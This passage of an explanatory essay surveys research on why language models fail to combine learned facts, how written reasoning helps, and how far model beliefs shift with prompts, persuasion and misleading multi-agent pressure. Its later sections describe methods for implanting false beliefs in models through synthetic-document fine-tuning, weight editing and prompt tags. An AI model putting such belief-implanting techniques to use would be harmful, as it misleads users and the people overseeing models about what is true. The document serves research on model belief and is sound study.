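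Shi concludes that the second step is intact and only the bridge is wrong. This seems nearly right, since most of the loss came from the bridge state. But the same replacement in Qwen2.5 before any fine-tuning gave 68 percent, so fine-tuning had probably done some damage elsewhere too.

### Training the state as well as the answer

If the state is the problem, it should help to train the model to produce a better one. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises a quantity called the language-modelling loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the words in its training text. It rewards the model for saying "Portugal" at the right moment, however it represents the country along the way. Shi added a second quantity, based on the same distance as before:

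L_read = ‖h(d) − e(o)‖² / ‖e(o)‖²

In this formula, d is a description such as "the country where gelato originated", and h(d) is the state of the model being trained at the end of that description. The symbol o is the new entity, Portugal, and e(o) is the original model's state after "This is about Portugal". The double bars mean the size of a list of numbers. L_read is 0 when the description puts the model being trained in the same state that the name put the original model in.

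A model could lower L_read by representing every country of origin as Portugal. To discourage this, Shi added a term L_keep, which applies the same measure to the descriptions of three other subjects, such as the countries where other foods originated. It increases when their states move away from where they were in the original model. The full quantity to minimise is

L = L_LM + w(L_read + L_keep)

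where L_LM is the language-modelling loss and w, which Shi set to 3, determines how much the other terms count.

This training reduced the distance at layer 24 from 0.79 to 0.16. Accuracy on the 213 questions rose from about 30 percent to 71, 62 and 63 percent on the three models, although the training included no two-hop questions. The model that had said "Rome" now answered "Lisbon". The models thus joined the new facts more reliably than the old ones, for which they had answered only a little over half the questions correctly. Stricter scoring, which rejects any answer that also names the bridge entity or the old answer, lowers all the figures but leaves their order the same. For Qwen2.5, it gives 15 percent after ordinary fine-tuning, 35 percent for the original facts, and 50 percent with the new method.

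L_keep only partly preserves what the model already knew. After the new training, Qwen2.5 still correctly answered 66 percent of the questions about other subjects with the same relation that it could answer before, compared with 42 percent after ordinary fine-tuning.

Accuracy depends heavily on the training target. When Shi replaced e(o) with a target that makes the model produce the word "Portugal", accuracy was 22 or 23 percent. With the word's embedding as the target, it was 25 to 27 percent. Both targets did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning, and both resemble targets that Balesni and colleagues had tried without success. Mixing in the embedding had worked almost perfectly for Fu and colleagues, but they used a looped model, which sends the state back to its first layer, and that layer normally receives embeddings. In an ordinary model, the middle layers receive states that earlier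 layers have already processed, and e(o) is such a state. In both experiments, the successful fix gave the layers the kind of input they normally receive.

The extra terms also helped when Shi trained Qwen2.5 again on true facts it already knew. On questions where the model could state both facts separately, accuracy rose from 75 to 89 percent, even though the training added no new information and hadn't covered the second fact in each question. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered accuracy to 57 percent. The improvement is a good example of what Elga and Rayo describe in people who solve the "mt" puzzle, where old information becomes available for a new purpose.

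Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, reached a similar diagnosis but proposed a different remedy. They taught six models obscure biomedical and academic facts, such as which gene an embryo expresses and which drug targets that gene. The models recalled at least 97 percent of the facts but correctly answered only 5 to 18 percent of the questions that joined two of them. Moving the starting entity's state from one layer to another within the same question raised this to between 18 and 54 percent. The improved scores depend on choosing the layers that work best, as in the earlier copying experiment.

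Dai and colleagues then trained models to make the starting entity's state in a middle layer resemble its state in a deeper one, which nearly doubled accuracy on a Qwen model. When Shi applied their method to changed facts, accuracy was only 11 to 25 percent, lower than with ordinary fine-tuning, and the training badly damaged the models' other knowledge. Dai's test joined two newly taught facts, while Shi's joined a changed fact to an old one, so the method may help in the first case and not the second. Still, a model's deeper-layer states don't seem to be reliable targets for training its middle layers.

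### Which piece is missing?

The explanations from Shi and from Zhang and colleagues seem to contradict each other, but their experiments concern different situations. The small transformer got the bridge entity right, but its upper layers couldn't supply the second fact. The fine-tuned models had the second fact but got the bridge entity wrong. The small transformer failed on second facts that had appeared only on their own. Shi's second facts were things like the capital of Portugal, which a large model has presumably met in many combinations, and the new fact was the first one in the chain.

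In the small transformer, the closest match to Shi's situation is the case where the first fact had appeared only on its own and the second had been part of combinations. The small model answered over 80 percent of these questions correctly, compared with about 30 percent for the fine-tuned models. The difference is likely due to how the models learned the first fact. The small model trained on all its facts together for 3.5 million steps, and came to represent entities consistently only late in that process. The fine-tuned models trained 40 times on a handful of sentences about one fact, which had to override an older fact about the same subject. A model can learn to repeat a sentence long before it can use a description of an entity the way it uses the entity's name.

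Researchers repaired both failures without teaching the model any fact it couldn't already state, so neither was due to ignorance. In Shi's models the problem was representation, because replacing one state recovered most of what they had lost. In the small transformer the problem was processing, because its upper layers received a usable representation of the bridge entity but couldn't use it to retrieve the second fact. One could call this missing knowledge if knowledge means what a particular layer can supply, but the model as a whole had the fact. The plain looped model built by Fu and colleagues separates the two problems, because running the same layers twice fixed the processing but not the representation.

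Models sometimes fail to combine facts for reasons unrelated to how they store them. In the birth-year test from *Physics of Language Models*, models had trouble even though the prompt contained every fact. The researchers describe this as a failure to follow the link from one person to another, because the trouble appeared before they added any distracting text. Changing the wording or the answer format made little difference.

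These experiments suggest that when the facts come from a model's weights, the model never retrieves the second fact, rather than retrieving both and failing to combine them. The fine-tuned model knew the capital of Portugal, but the phrase "the country where gelato originated" didn't cue that knowledge. In this, the model resembles Lucille, who needed to hear the name Gretl, more than the chess player, who had every fact in view. The small transformer also failed to retrieve the second fact, but there the cue was good and the layers that received it couldn't use it to retrieve the fact.

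Both problems probably affect the question about Russ and Hay. The marriage is a newly taught fact, so "Russ's spouse" may not work like the name "Hay", and no training question about the 243 test couples used Hay's birthplace as a second fact. The question about Nadia's favourite language has only the first problem, because the model learned who created Scala in its original training. That would explain why Llama 3 8B could sometimes name Scala's creator but never did better than chance on the birthplaces. One could test this by teaching a model that a new person works for one of the spouses from the 450 demonstration couples, then asking where that person's employer was born. The model has already used that birthplace in combined questions, so if this explanation is right, it should do better than it did with Russ.

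## What does written reasoning add?

A model that can't immediately say where Russ's spouse was born can start by writing "Russ is married to Hay". This splits the two-hop question into two questions that the model learned to answer in training: whom Russ married and where Hay was born.

Writing the name down avoids both problems that stop models from joining facts silently. The written name is the kind of input from which the model learned the birthplace. The second question also gets a fresh pass through all the layers, so it doesn't matter which ones store that fact.

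A measurement by Shi helps to explain why the first written step is so much easier than the silent one. Shi took 1,302 facts that Qwen2.5 could state, and used a method that converts an internal state into the words it makes most likely. At the point where the model states a fact, the right entity was among the top ten words for 78 percent of the facts. When a question only described the entity in order to ask something else, the entity was among the top ten for at most 0.1 percent, in any layer from 8 to 26. The model may still represent the entity in some other form, as Biran and colleagues found with a different method. But a question about Russ's spouse rarely makes a model likely to produce the word "Hay", whereas a chain of thought starts with a sentence that needs that word.

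In principle, a model could get the same benefit without writing anything. For their second round of processing, the successful models that Zhang and Chen built receive the bridge entity in the form it would have if the word were in the input. But these models succeeded when training rewarded only the final answer. When they were trained to predict every word of the text, as ordinary language models are, their accuracy rose and then fell because they lost the ability to take the second step, even with the bridge entity in the right form.

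### The same questions with and without reasoning

*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* compares answers given with and without written reasoning. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could reason in writing, it answered 96.8 percent of Greenblatt's questions correctly, with more than 95 percent correct at each of two, three and four hops. When it had to answer immediately, it did worse than the older Opus 4, which got 31 percent of the two-hop questions and 7 percent of the three-hop ones. Without written reasoning, every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions.

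Opus 4.5 answered 99.7 percent of the single-fact questions correctly. If its only errors came from recalling single facts, and those errors were independent, it would answer about 98.8 percent of four-hop questions correctly (0.997⁴). Its score with written reasoning is close to that, so combining the facts added few errors.

Some of the benefit of writing might come from the extra text, regardless of its content. Greenblatt tested this by adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question. The 60 percent score given earlier for Gemini 3 Pro includes this help.

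| Model and question | Question alone | With numbers from 1 to 300 added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, two hops | 46% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, three hops | 18% | 34% |
| Opus 4, two hops | 17% | 31% |
| Opus 4, three hops | 5% | 7% |

(Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so Greenblatt used a workaround, and puts the chance that this seriously inflated its scores at a little under 10 percent.)

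The added numbers are the same for every question, so they can't identify the bridge entity. They also don't carry a result from the last layer back to the first. They presumably help by giving the model more places to compute in parallel. Repeating the question several times works about as well. But the gap between 31 percent and more than 95 percent is too large for extra text alone to explain.

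In another of Greenblatt's tests, models without written reasoning could usually add two facts they recalled, but they usually failed when they had to use the sum to recall a third. Asked to add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered correctly 128 times out of 128. On a larger set of such sums, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7 percent and Gemini 89.0 percent. When Greenblatt asked for the element whose atomic number equals the sum, Opus 4.5 fell to 7.3 percent and Gemini to 36.0 percent, although the facts to be added were of much the same kind.

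A model can look up both numbers in a sum at once, but it has to finish the sum before it can look up the element. Written reasoning therefore seems to matter most when one lookup depends on the result of another.

But written reasoning doesn't always help. The training that taught Llama 3 8B about Russ and Hay also included step-by-step answers about other couples. When Balesni and colleagues left those answers out, the model recalled the single facts about as well as before but did much worse on questions that combined them, even when told to work step by step. The model has to write a useful first step, and fine-tuning on isolated facts apparently didn't teach it to do that reliably.

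### How long the joining lasts

Written reasoning resembles the way Watson works out Moriarty's bet, but they differ in what a finished step changes. In the simple model in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, each step permanently adds its information to every row of Watson's table. So if another of Moriarty's associates offered him the same bet the next day, he could turn it down at once.

Writing a step doesn't change a model's weights, which determine how it responds to any text. An access table for the model would have a row for each kind of prompt. The row for the bare question about Russ's spouse lacks the birthplace. The row for the same question followed by "Russ is married to Hay" contains it, and did so before the model wrote anything. Writing the sentence changes which row applies, whereas Watson's thinking changes what the rows contain. When someone asks the bare question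 in a new conversation, the first row applies, so the model has to write the step again.

One way to make the gain last is to save the conclusion in a file and add it to later prompts, which works as long as a person or program keeps adding it. Another is to train the model on the conclusion. This changes the weights, so it is closer to what happens to Watson, but the gain may be narrow. Training on immediate answers about 450 couples didn't help the models of Balesni and colleagues with any other couple. And if the reversal curse applies here, a model that learned that Russ's spouse was born in Showing might be unable to say whose spouse was born there.

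Most people keep some trace of what they have worked out, though it can fade, while a model keeps none once the text of its reasoning is gone. Egan's friend will probably remember about the computer the next time the power fails, without keeping notes, but may have forgotten again in ten years.

### Sound steps and a wrong answer

In Elga and Rayo's model, Watson also can't complete every step and miss the conclusion, because there is no further step that could go wrong. A person or language model reasoning in writing can still miss the conclusion after completing every step.

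Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, give an example in which Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, was asked which film's director was born first, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*. The model correctly wrote that Norman Jewison directed *Moonstruck* and was born in 1926, that Nicole Holofcener directed *Please Give* and was born in 1960, and that Jewison was born before Holofcener. It then answered "*Please Give*".

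To find out how common this is, the researchers gave each of three models 866 questions, with all the necessary evidence in the prompt. Two people independently judged each of the 2,598 responses, and a third settled their disagreements. The judges assessed whether the evidence and the earlier steps supported each step, and whether the reasoning as a whole addressed the question and established the model's answer.

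In 313 responses, the reasoning as a whole failed this second test. In 145 of these, or 46.3 percent, every single step was sound. Those 145 responses failed in different ways:

- In 69, the reasoning established the right answer, but the model gave a different one.
- In 51, the reasoning pursued something other than what the question asked.
- In 25, the reasoning stopped before it had established the right answer.

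The 69 cases are the hardest to fit into a theory that thinking consists of making information available, because the conclusion was stated plainly in the model's input and the model still didn't use it. One possible explanation is that the answer came partly from some other process, such as a tendency to favour the film that the question names first. The study didn't test this. It also found 28 correct answers that the written reasoning didn't support, so a model's reasoning doesn't always explain its correct answers either.

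These failures occurred in under 6 percent of all responses, and the three models are much weaker than the best ones now available. But the failures made up 27.3 percent of the wrong answers, and they are easy to overlook. Chu and colleagues tested three automatic tools that check a model's claims against the evidence, each set to wrongly flag at most 5 percent of the good responses. The best tool caught 11.0 percent of the responses whose steps were all sound but insufficient, compared with 40.8 percent of those with an unsound step. Separate checks on whether the reasoning addressed the question, and on whether it led to the answer, each caught about 42 percent.

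Some kinds of training can reduce the problem. The existing fine-tuning methods that the researchers tried made individual steps more reliable and answers more accurate, but made the reasoning as a whole less likely to support the answer. Their own method improved both by teaching models to change their reasoning when the question changes, and their answer when the reasoning changes.

### Noticing what no question points to

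The question about Russ's spouse mentions both a marriage and a birthplace, which helps the model find the facts it needs to combine. Egan's friend had no such help, because nobody asked whether a computer would start in a house without power. Thinking in writing wouldn't have helped if the friend had written "The television is off, so I'll check my email", since that sentence doesn't mention that computers need power.

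Two-hop tests measure how well a model joins facts that a question points to. Noticing unprompted that two facts are relevant to each other is a different task, as the story of the general and the tumour showed in people. Under Elga and Rayo's choice rule, Watson should attend to whatever he expects to be useful, but the friend did not expect it to be useful to think about the computer's power supply.

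In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing whether models notice things. They gave five well-known cities meaningless names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, then fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between these cities and others at least 2,000 kilometres away. No training document identified any of the five cities or asked the model to identify them.

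When the researchers later asked which city a name stood for, the models answered correctly 56 percent of the time on average, with no written reasoning and no distances in the prompt. They could also use what they had inferred to pick a common food in the city from a list of foods from neighbouring countries, giving the right one a probability of 57 percent.

The models seem to have worked out the locations during training. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the training documents in GPT-3.5's prompt and asked for an immediate answer, the model essentially failed. In two-hop tests, models combine facts in the prompt more easily than facts from fine-tuning, but those tests need only two facts, while locating a city requires a calculation over many distances. The result of training also stayed in the weights, so the models could use it to answer questions about both countries and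 food. In that respect, it resembles Watson's lasting gain more than a chain of thought does.

Models could work out where City 50337 was but not where Russ's spouse was born, probably because training rewarded only the first inference. A model that places the city in Paris can predict thousands of distances better. But knowing that Russ's spouse was born in Showing doesn't help a model predict that Russ is married to Hay, or that Hay was born in Showing.

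The shared name probably also helped, by marking all the distances as facts about one place. In another task, the researchers trained models on the outputs of two mathematical functions without naming either. The models did poorly at picking out the two functions from a list of five, though better than a baseline. When they had to apply one newly learned function to the result of another, they beat the baseline by only 6 percent, even after training on examples with other functions. The models that learned about Russ and Hay had similar trouble using one newly learned fact to reach another.

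GPT-3.5 is now a very old model. GPT-4 did better on every task where the researchers compared the two, and they thought the ability might grow with model size. *Connecting the Dots* still judged the ability too unreliable in the models of 2024 to matter much for safety.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) discusses related findings that models can describe the behaviour their training is teaching them, and that they absorb more from sources their other training data shows to be reliable than from unreliable ones. In these cases too, many training examples share a pattern, and a model that learns the pattern can predict them better. Egan's friend had to connect one power cut with one fact about the computer. Training on two isolated facts like these gives a model no comparable reason to connect them.

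## How far do a model's beliefs change with the prompt?

A model that can't combine two facts usually just gets an answer wrong, but some models also give answers that conflict. For example, models that Shi trained on a person's change of citizenship could name Japan as her country and then name the head of state of her old country. Whether such a conflict is a sign of fragmentation depends on why the answer changed.

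Suppose a model puts the chance that a patient has kidney disease at 40 percent, and later at 20 percent. There are three likely causes:

- The prompt now contains new evidence, such as a normal blood test.
- The user has applied pressure or persuasion, for example by insisting that 40 percent is far too high.
- The user has reworded the question or set a different task, without adding any evidence.

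A person or model with a single coherent set of beliefs should change their answer when given new evidence. A change that follows pressure from the user is harder to interpret. The model may have changed its mind or may only be agreeing, and the user's disagreement is itself weak evidence if the user might know better. Only a change that follows rewording is direct evidence of fragmentation, because rewording a question gives a coherent thinker no reason to change their answer. Even then, the answers may differ by chance or because the model misunderstood one of the questions.

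### The same odds in three wordings

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, directly tested the effect of rewording. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players in the game Werewolf who might secretly be werewolves, and social-science experiments whose results the model had to predict. They asked 16 separate questions about every case, three about how likely something was and thirteen that required a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

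Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. One set asked the model:

- to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 33.3 percent
- to decide whether to screen, given that missing a sick patient costs twice as much as screening a healthy one
- to accept or decline a bet that gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise

If p is the probability of disease, the bet gains 2p − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above 1/3. The costs give the same threshold. So a model that puts the probability at 40 percent should screen the patient under both instructions and take the bet, unless it is risk-averse.

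Smolin and Wilder then asked whether one number per case, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, could account for all 16 answers. They estimated this number from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered 80 to 95 percent of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Less capable models were much less predictable. Their thresholds also depended on the wording, and they often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision. These effects were largely absent in the strongest models.

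Reluctance to bet doesn't require two beliefs, since a cautious person with one belief would also be reluctant. Two further results count more directly against fragmentation in the strongest models. When Smolin and Wilder described each case with two numbers instead of one, their predictions hardly improved, though they should have if the model's decisions drew on a different assessment of the patient from the one it reported. And in the best models, the stated probability alone predicted the other answers over 90 percent as well as a model's remaining answers did together. D.F. would have done badly on a test like this, because she could post a card through a slot but couldn't report the slot's angle.

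But the test conditions favoured finding unified beliefs, because every prompt contained all the evidence about the case and asked the model to reason before answering. The failures with Russ and Hay occurred when models had to retrieve facts from their weights and answer at once. A model could pass this test and still fail in those conditions.

Models can also give different answers to an identical prompt, because they generate text partly at random. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate passages of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then collected five independent probability estimates after each passage. Differences between passages accounted for about half of the variation in a model's estimates for a case. A model's estimates also predicted its decisions better when both followed the same passage.

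The model got no new evidence between passages, but this isn't a clear case of fragmentation either. Anyone who knew where Lewis was could predict which map of Princeton he would use, whereas nothing about the model's situation determines which line of reasoning it will take. The model is more like the people who guessed differently about the world's airports on two occasions. Once it has written a passage, though, that passage becomes part of the prompt and is an elicitation condition for everything that follows.

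### The same evidence in two forms

Two answers can agree now and still come apart later. Someone who knows nothing about a coin and then sees k heads in n tosses should give the next toss a probability of heads of

(k + 1) / (n + 2).

One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give an estimate of 1/2 for the chance of heads. One more head raises the first estimate to 3/5 but the second only to 22/43, or about 0.51. The second belief is firmer because more evidence supports it.

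Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, compared two ways of presenting the same evidence. They gave nine models either a full list of coin tosses or just the number of heads and tails, then added new tosses and measured how far the models' estimates moved. From this they calculated how many new tosses the old evidence was worth to the models. For 64 tosses, the answer should be 64 either way. The models treated the list as worth between 20 and 53 tosses and the totals as worth between 9 and 151. The largest model, with 397 billion weights, came no closer to 64 than models with 8 billion.

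In smaller models, the task also determined which information affected the answer. When Llama 3.1 8B continued a sequence of tosses, its predictions largely followed a list of 64 earlier tosses, and a rate stated explicitly in the prompt had almost no effect. When it estimated the number of heads in the next hundred tosses, it followed the stated rate, and the list had almost no effect on its answer. Both tasks depend on the same fact about the coin. An access table for this model would have the list's information in the row for continuing the sequence and the stated rate in the row for estimating.

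This is a pure case of rewording, and it fits Schwarz's account of information that isn't in the format a task requires. The models could often convert the information into that format. After Qwen3-8B counted the heads aloud, its estimate followed the list almost perfectly. When models first wrote out the totals in a reasoning step, they treated 64 tosses as worth between 58 and 67, whichever form they had started with. Reasoning may also explain why Smolin and Wilder found so much more agreement in capable models, since their prompts always asked for it.

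### Arguments, pressure and long documents

Most of the dramatic reports of models changing their beliefs don't involve rewording the question. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions before and after four kinds of activity. In debates, two models argued opposite sides of a moral dilemma or of whether to answer a risky request. In the persuasion tests, one model spent ten rounds trying to change the other's mind. For political questions such as whether to support gun control, models either read long texts by political and historical figures or researched the topic on the web. The researchers also gave the models tasks in which the choice of action implied a view, such as booking a vegan restaurant.

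| Condition | Cause it mainly tests | GPT-5: answers changed | GPT-5: actions changed | Claude Sonnet 4: answers changed | Claude Sonnet 4: actions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Persuasion, mixed with arguments | 54.7% | 40.6% | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Persuasion with facts | Persuasion, mixed with evidence | 72.7% | 43.3% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| Reading | New evidence and one-sided argument | 13.5% | 10.1% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
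| Research | New evidence that the model finds itself | 1.7% | 9.9% | 10.6% | 14.9% |

A coherent thinker could make many of these changes. Good arguments about a moral dilemma should sometimes change people's minds, and a model can agree to answer a request it had refused without changing any belief about the world. But the content of the arguments can't explain all of the changes. GPT-5 changed 62.9 percent of its answers when the other model appealed to social norms and 64.4 percent when the other model cited the views of high-status people, almost as many as when the other model offered relevant facts.

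Two of the results come closer to testing for fragmentation. First, Geng and colleagues masked the 200 sentences in each text that were most similar in meaning to the political question. In this smaller test, Grok 4 changed 90 percent of its answers after reading conservative texts, with or without those sentences. With the sentences masked, DeepSeek V3.1 changed fewer answers after conservative texts but more after progressive ones. If a text changes an answer without bearing on the question, it works more like a change of setting than like evidence. But similarity of meaning is a crude test of relevance, because a general argument for small government bears on gun control even if it never mentions guns.

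Second, Geng and colleagues found that GPT-5's and Claude's answers shifted early in a conversation, while their actions kept changing as it went on. A model that says one thing and acts on another after the same conversation might well have two belief states, like the friend who knows the power is off but goes along to the computer anyway. But the percentages don't show whether a model's answer and action conflicted on the same question, so they can't establish that either model had two belief states.

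Pressure also changes a model's answers to factual questions that it seems to know perfectly. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, such as a report that six other AI agents had given the same wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8 percent.

The researchers also measured how well models knew related facts. For a question about who held a certain office, for example, they might ask about the rest of that person's career. In a separate set of tests, they compared the 35 percent of facts whose related facts the model knew best with the 35 percent whose related facts it knew worst. Qwen3 answered nearly all the questions in both groups correctly at first, but under pressure from other agents its accuracy fell to 82 percent on the first group and 71 percent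 on the second.

When Xu and colleagues put the misleading material in sources such as news reports or social media posts, step-by-step reasoning lowered the model's accuracy on the better-connected facts from 85 to 66 percent, perhaps because it gave the misleading text more chances to influence the answer. Asking the model to reconsider its answer raised accuracy to 90 percent.

These errors show that perfect consistency on one question, asked the same way each time, is poor evidence of a firm belief. They alone don't show that the model had two beliefs, because deferring to six agents who agree can be sensible.

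### How well a belief survives alongside others

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, propose a way to measure how firmly a model holds a belief without arguing with it. They start with every statement the model doesn't reject, whether it believes the statement or is undecided. Then they ask how many of those statements the model could suppose to be true and still hold the belief. For a belief P, the stability score is

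γ(P) = (number of other statements x with Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of other statements).

Pr(P | x) is the probability the model gives P supposing x is true, and t is the threshold for belief. Suppose a model gives "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" the same probability, 0.9, and t is 0.6. There are five statements it doesn't reject, including "Oslo is in Sweden", about which it is undecided. The probabilities in this table are invented.

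| Supposing that ... | "Paris is in France" | "Oslo is in Norway" |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | – | 0.88 |
| Oslo is in Norway | 0.91 | – |
| Lima is in Peru | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Cairo is in Egypt | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Oslo is in Sweden | 0.85 | 0.30 |

The belief about Paris stays above 0.6 in all four cases, so its stability is 1. The belief about Oslo is above 0.6 in only two, so its stability is 0.5, even though the model was equally confident of both.

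The two failures mean different things. Anyone who supposes that Oslo is in Sweden should doubt that it is in Norway, so the failure in the last row is a proper response to information. Supposing that Cairo is in Egypt should make no difference, and if it does, that looks more like fragmentation. The score counts both failures equally. It also doesn't show which suppositions cause failures, so two models with a score of 0.5 could fail in opposite conditions, like Elga and Rayo's two witnesses.

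To estimate these probabilities, Dies and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal states whether the model treats a statement as true, false or neither. They estimated the conditional probabilities by applying a probe to sentences of the form "Given x, P". They tested 12 models with 3 to 72 billion weights on three kinds of fact.

| Domain | Median of the models' average stability | Models whose less stable beliefs moved more under challenge | Median difference in movement |
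|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 0.88 | 10 of 12 | 0.011 |
| Uses of medicines | 0.71 | 10 of 12 | 0.026 |
| Definitions of words | 0.74 | 10 of 12 | 0.022 |

City locations had the highest median stability in every model except Llama 3.2 3B, which was most stable on definitions. Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5 7B were much less stable on medicines than larger models from the same families, but size had no consistent effect overall.

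The last two columns come from a separate test of behaviour. Dies and colleagues paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, then challenged the model three times about each. They measured how much the probability of the model's original answer moved per challenge, on a scale from 0 to 1. It moved more for the less stable belief in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain, but the differences were small. The researchers could be reasonably confident of a difference in that direction in only 11 of the 36.

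A score of 0.71 means that the typical belief about a medicine fell below the threshold on 29 percent of suppositions, even though most statements about other medicines should be irrelevant to it. The probe may be partly responsible for this low score. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, had found in smaller, older models that unrelated sentences, and even strings of random characters, could change what similar probes detect. When Dies and colleagues estimated the conditional probabilities a second way, the scores were much closer to 1, but the beliefs ranked in a similar order. The rankings are therefore more trustworthy than the scores.

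### False facts that researchers implant

Researchers can also test how far a belief extends by creating one. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave 24 false facts to Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, ranging from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They compared three methods. The first stated the fact in a prompt, using the most convincing of 20 versions. The second, AlphaEdit, directly altered the weights that link a subject to a fact about it. The third fine-tuned the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true.

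The researchers then tested how deeply the model held each belief. For example, if it believed that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, they checked whether it would use that temperature in code for a smart oven, and whether it would allow for it when estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. They also tested whether the model kept the belief when told to answer from first principles, and after four rounds of argument with another model. Finally, they checked whether its internal states for the claim resembled those for claims it had always taken to be true.

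| Method | Use in remote contexts | Survival of challenge | Internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Good, except for the least plausible facts | Poor | Like those for true statements on a standard probe, except for the least plausible facts |
| Direct editing | Poor | Poor | Poor match with true statements |
| Synthetic documents | Good, though weaker for the least plausible facts | Good, except for some of the least plausible facts | Like those for true statements on a standard probe, except for the least plausible facts |

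Direct editing often implanted one consequence of a fact without the others, much like the changed facts that Shi's models could state but not use. The documents were effective because they were varied. When Slocum and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model on paraphrases of a single description, it answered direct questions about as well as with varied documents, but used the fact much less in contexts only distantly related to it. A Qwen model kept its implanted beliefs even when it reasoned for up to about 1,200 tokens, and it rarely changed its position partway through.

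The internal evidence is less clear than the standard probe suggests. In a stricter test on a smaller model, Slocum and colleagues trained probes to separate implanted falsehoods from truths. The probes could still pick out most of the falsehoods, except the most plausible ones implanted through synthetic documents. They point out that a probe's success needn't mean the model disbelieved a falsehood, since the documents also had an unusual style.

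The collapse of the prompted beliefs isn't surprising, because a prompt gives the model one source's word against everything it learned in training, and a later challenge gives it a reason to distrust that source. This is a response to evidence and pressure, so two belief states aren't needed to explain it. The model may also never have held the belief. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) found that when Qwen3-8B went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always cited the prompt as its source. Decoding the model's internal states also turned up words such as "false" and "wrong".

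Sutradhar and Roger trained a language model to treat false facts stated in its prompt as its own knowledge. They fine-tuned it on documents about thousands of false facts, with a short statement of the relevant fact in a special tag before each document. After training on 10,000 facts, the model acted on new false facts in the tag, without citing the prompt, in 86 percent of its answers to simple questions, up from 9 percent before training. It still gave up these beliefs under pressure more easily than a model fine-tuned on the particular fact. So training partly determines whether a model treats a sentence in its prompt as a belief or as an instruction to play along.

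The clearest conflict in these experiments came from a model that Slocum and colleagues had fine-tuned on a false inverse cube law of gravity. The model used the law to solve physics problems, but when shown a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong, it correctly said the law was false. The weights were the same, and neither task supplied any evidence about gravity. Asking what is wrong implies that there is a mistake, which might lead a model to pick the claim that fits worst with everything else it has learned. But a physics student who had made up their mind about the law, either way, wouldn't both use it to solve problems and name it as the mistake. Like Elga and Rayo's witnesses, the model relied on contradictory information for different tasks.

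## What should we say a model believes when its answers depend on the prompt?

A change of citizenship, like those Shi taught to models, is a simpler case than the model with two views of gravity. Suppose Clara gives up her Brazilian citizenship and becomes a citizen of Japan, and a model that already knows both countries' heads of state learns this through fine-tuning. The model answers "Japan" when asked which country Clara is a citizen of, but when asked for the head of state of Clara's country, it immediately names the president of Brazil. If the prompt states that Clara is a citizen of Japan and that Japan's head of state is the emperor, the model names the emperor.

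The case is imaginary, but real models have made each of these moves. The model's access table would look like this:

| Elicitation condition | Information the model can use at once |
|---|---|
| Someone asks for Clara's citizenship | Clara is a citizen of Japan |
| Someone asks for Japan's head of state | Japan's head of state is the emperor |
| Someone asks for the head of state of Clara's country | Clara is a citizen of Brazil, and Brazil's head of state is its president |
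| Someone states both new facts about Clara and Japan, then asks the same question | Clara is a citizen of Japan, and Japan's head of state is the emperor |

The last row shows that the model can combine the two facts when the prompt contains both. It doesn't show that the model has stored either fact, because a model that had learned nothing about Clara in training could also answer correctly.

A single answer is not enough evidence for the row about Clara's country, because the model may just link the phrase "head of state of Clara's country" to the president's name without using any information about her citizenship. We could test this by asking for the capital, currency and official language of Clara's country. If the model answers Brasília, the real and Portuguese, the row is probably right. If it answers Tokyo, the yen and Japanese, the row should contain only the president's name.

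Elga and Rayo designed access tables for people and imagined using them for aliens, so applying one to a language model extends their account. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) survey positions on whether models have beliefs, ranging from the view that the question rests on a category error to the view that models literally have beliefs. None of these positions divides a model's beliefs into fragments.

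### Four descriptions of the same model

There are at least four things we could say about this model:

- It believes that Clara is a citizen of Japan.
- It doesn't believe that.
- It believes that she is a citizen of Japan and that she is a citizen of Brazil instead.
- It has the information that she is a citizen of Japan, but only for some tasks.

If the model simply believes that Clara is a citizen of Japan, it should name the emperor. Poor reasoning could explain why it doesn't, just as it could explain why a chess player misses a checkmate, but it wouldn't explain why the model names the president of Brazil in particular.

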